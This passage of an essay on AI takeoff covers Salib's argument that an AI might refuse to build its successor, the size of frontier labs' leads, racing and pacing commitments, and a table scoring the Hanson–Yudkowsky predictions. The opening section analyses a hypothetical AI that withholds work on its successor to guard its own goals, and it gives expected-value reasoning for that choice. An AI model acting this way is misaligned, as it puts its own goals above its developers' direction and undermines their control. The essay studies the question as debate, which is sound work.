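Salib argued in 2024 that an AI might refuse to help build its successor, because it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. In AI Frontiers, he and Goldstein compare the AI's position to that of people deciding whether to make powerful AI now. Everyone else in this discussion assumes that AI systems will help to build their successors.

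Suppose an AI expects to achieve 30% of what it wants without building a successor. A successor would achieve 90% if it shared the AI's goals and nothing if it didn't. Building it makes sense only if the chance of shared goals is above one in three. An AI that understood its own training no better than its developers do might well estimate a lower chance.

One reply is that the AI may not be able to keep things as they are. If a rival is about to build a powerful system anyway, doing nothing might leave the AI with only 9% of what it wants, and then a one-in-ten chance of shared goals is enough to justify self-improvement. Salib's comparison with people also weakens his argument, since many AI developers say AI might kill everyone but build it anyway, partly because they expect others to.

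An AI could also improve itself without changing its weights, for example by running more copies or writing itself better tools. The reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained in August 2026 also showed no sign of pursuing reward beyond its current task, so a model like that has no reason to refuse to work on its successor. Salib's argument therefore offers some reassurance about the AI that the early writers feared most, but very little about the automated research now under way.

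### How far ahead is the leader?

No company has gained a large lead so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the models that have set records on its index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record in March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 about two weeks later. Gemini 3 Pro won it back for Google in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later. The last two scores differed by 2 points, less than the uncertainty in either. At that year's pace of about 15 points, the gap amounts to seven weeks of progress.

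A year later the leaders were Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2026 Epoch found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. But Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models, noted that Astra scored slightly lower on various benchmarks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

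These comparisons leave out unreleased models. METR's estimate for Anthropic included internal models, and OpenAI's loss data include one that is further ahead of GPT-6.2. Two companies with equal products could therefore differ considerably in the models their own researchers use, which is the difference that matters for automated research.

A small gap now is also weak evidence that the gap would stay small if progress sped up. Suppose one company stays two months ahead of another. At 15 points a year, its lead is 2.5 points, which few customers would notice. If both companies progressed ten times as fast, a two-month lead would be 25 points, far more than the 14 points that separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from the model that held the record a year later. The lead would have to shrink to about six days to stay at 2.5 points.

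Whether the leader's lead would shrink depends on how rivals catch up. If they rely on hiring one another's staff, reading papers and studying released products, they may not catch up much faster when research speeds up, and it would be even harder if the leader kept its best model to itself. If their own AI can rediscover the leader's methods, they may catch up faster too. A shortage of chips would also slow the leader, unless it could buy up the supply.

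The companies could agree to go no faster than they can manage safely. Pachocki has proposed that each developer commit not to pass certain levels of loss until it can better understand and monitor its models, and Kaplan is interested in shared measures for this purpose. But a developer that kept going while the others waited would take the lead, and Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Preventing such races was one of the attractions Bostrom saw in a singleton.

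### Hanson and Yudkowsky, so far

The debate of 2008 was about a future that has partly arrived, so some of the expectations can now be checked.

| Expectation | Who held it | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do AI research will speed up its own improvement | Yudkowsky | Probably right, though much of the evidence is secret |
| The really fast part begins when an AI fully understands its own source code | Yudkowsky | Wrong so far: progress sped up while the weights stayed unreadable |
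| A small team with little data can build the decisive system | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
| AI projects will be too different to use one another's improvements | Yudkowsky | Wrong: similar methods work for all the leading companies |
| One project will leave the rest far behind within two years at most | Yudkowsky | Open, with no sign of it yet |
| Progress needs many small improvements as well as a few big ideas | Hanson | Mostly right, but AI now makes many of the small ones |
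| No AI project will suddenly outrun all the others | Hanson | Right so far |
| Feedback loops usually add up to steady exponential growth | Hanson | A good guide for years, but doubtful since late 2025 |
| The next great jump in growth will probably come from copies of human brains | Hanson | Looks wrong: trained networks got there first |

Yudkowsky also predicted that a mind without insight into its own workings would not keep improving smoothly past the smartest people. Trained networks now outperform those people at some tasks whose results can be checked, such as making a training program faster, though nobody first gave the networks that insight. They have not outperformed them at choosing what to research. If they do, and still can't read their own weights, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about something he considered important.

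Hanson's view on whether there would be a single winner has held up better, but mostly over a period in which people did the research. He thought progress required a large community, but that community no longer has to consist of people. At OpenAI, agents already put in three times as many working days as the researchers. With enough chips, a company could one day have a community of that size to itself, and it would not have to share the small improvements that community made.
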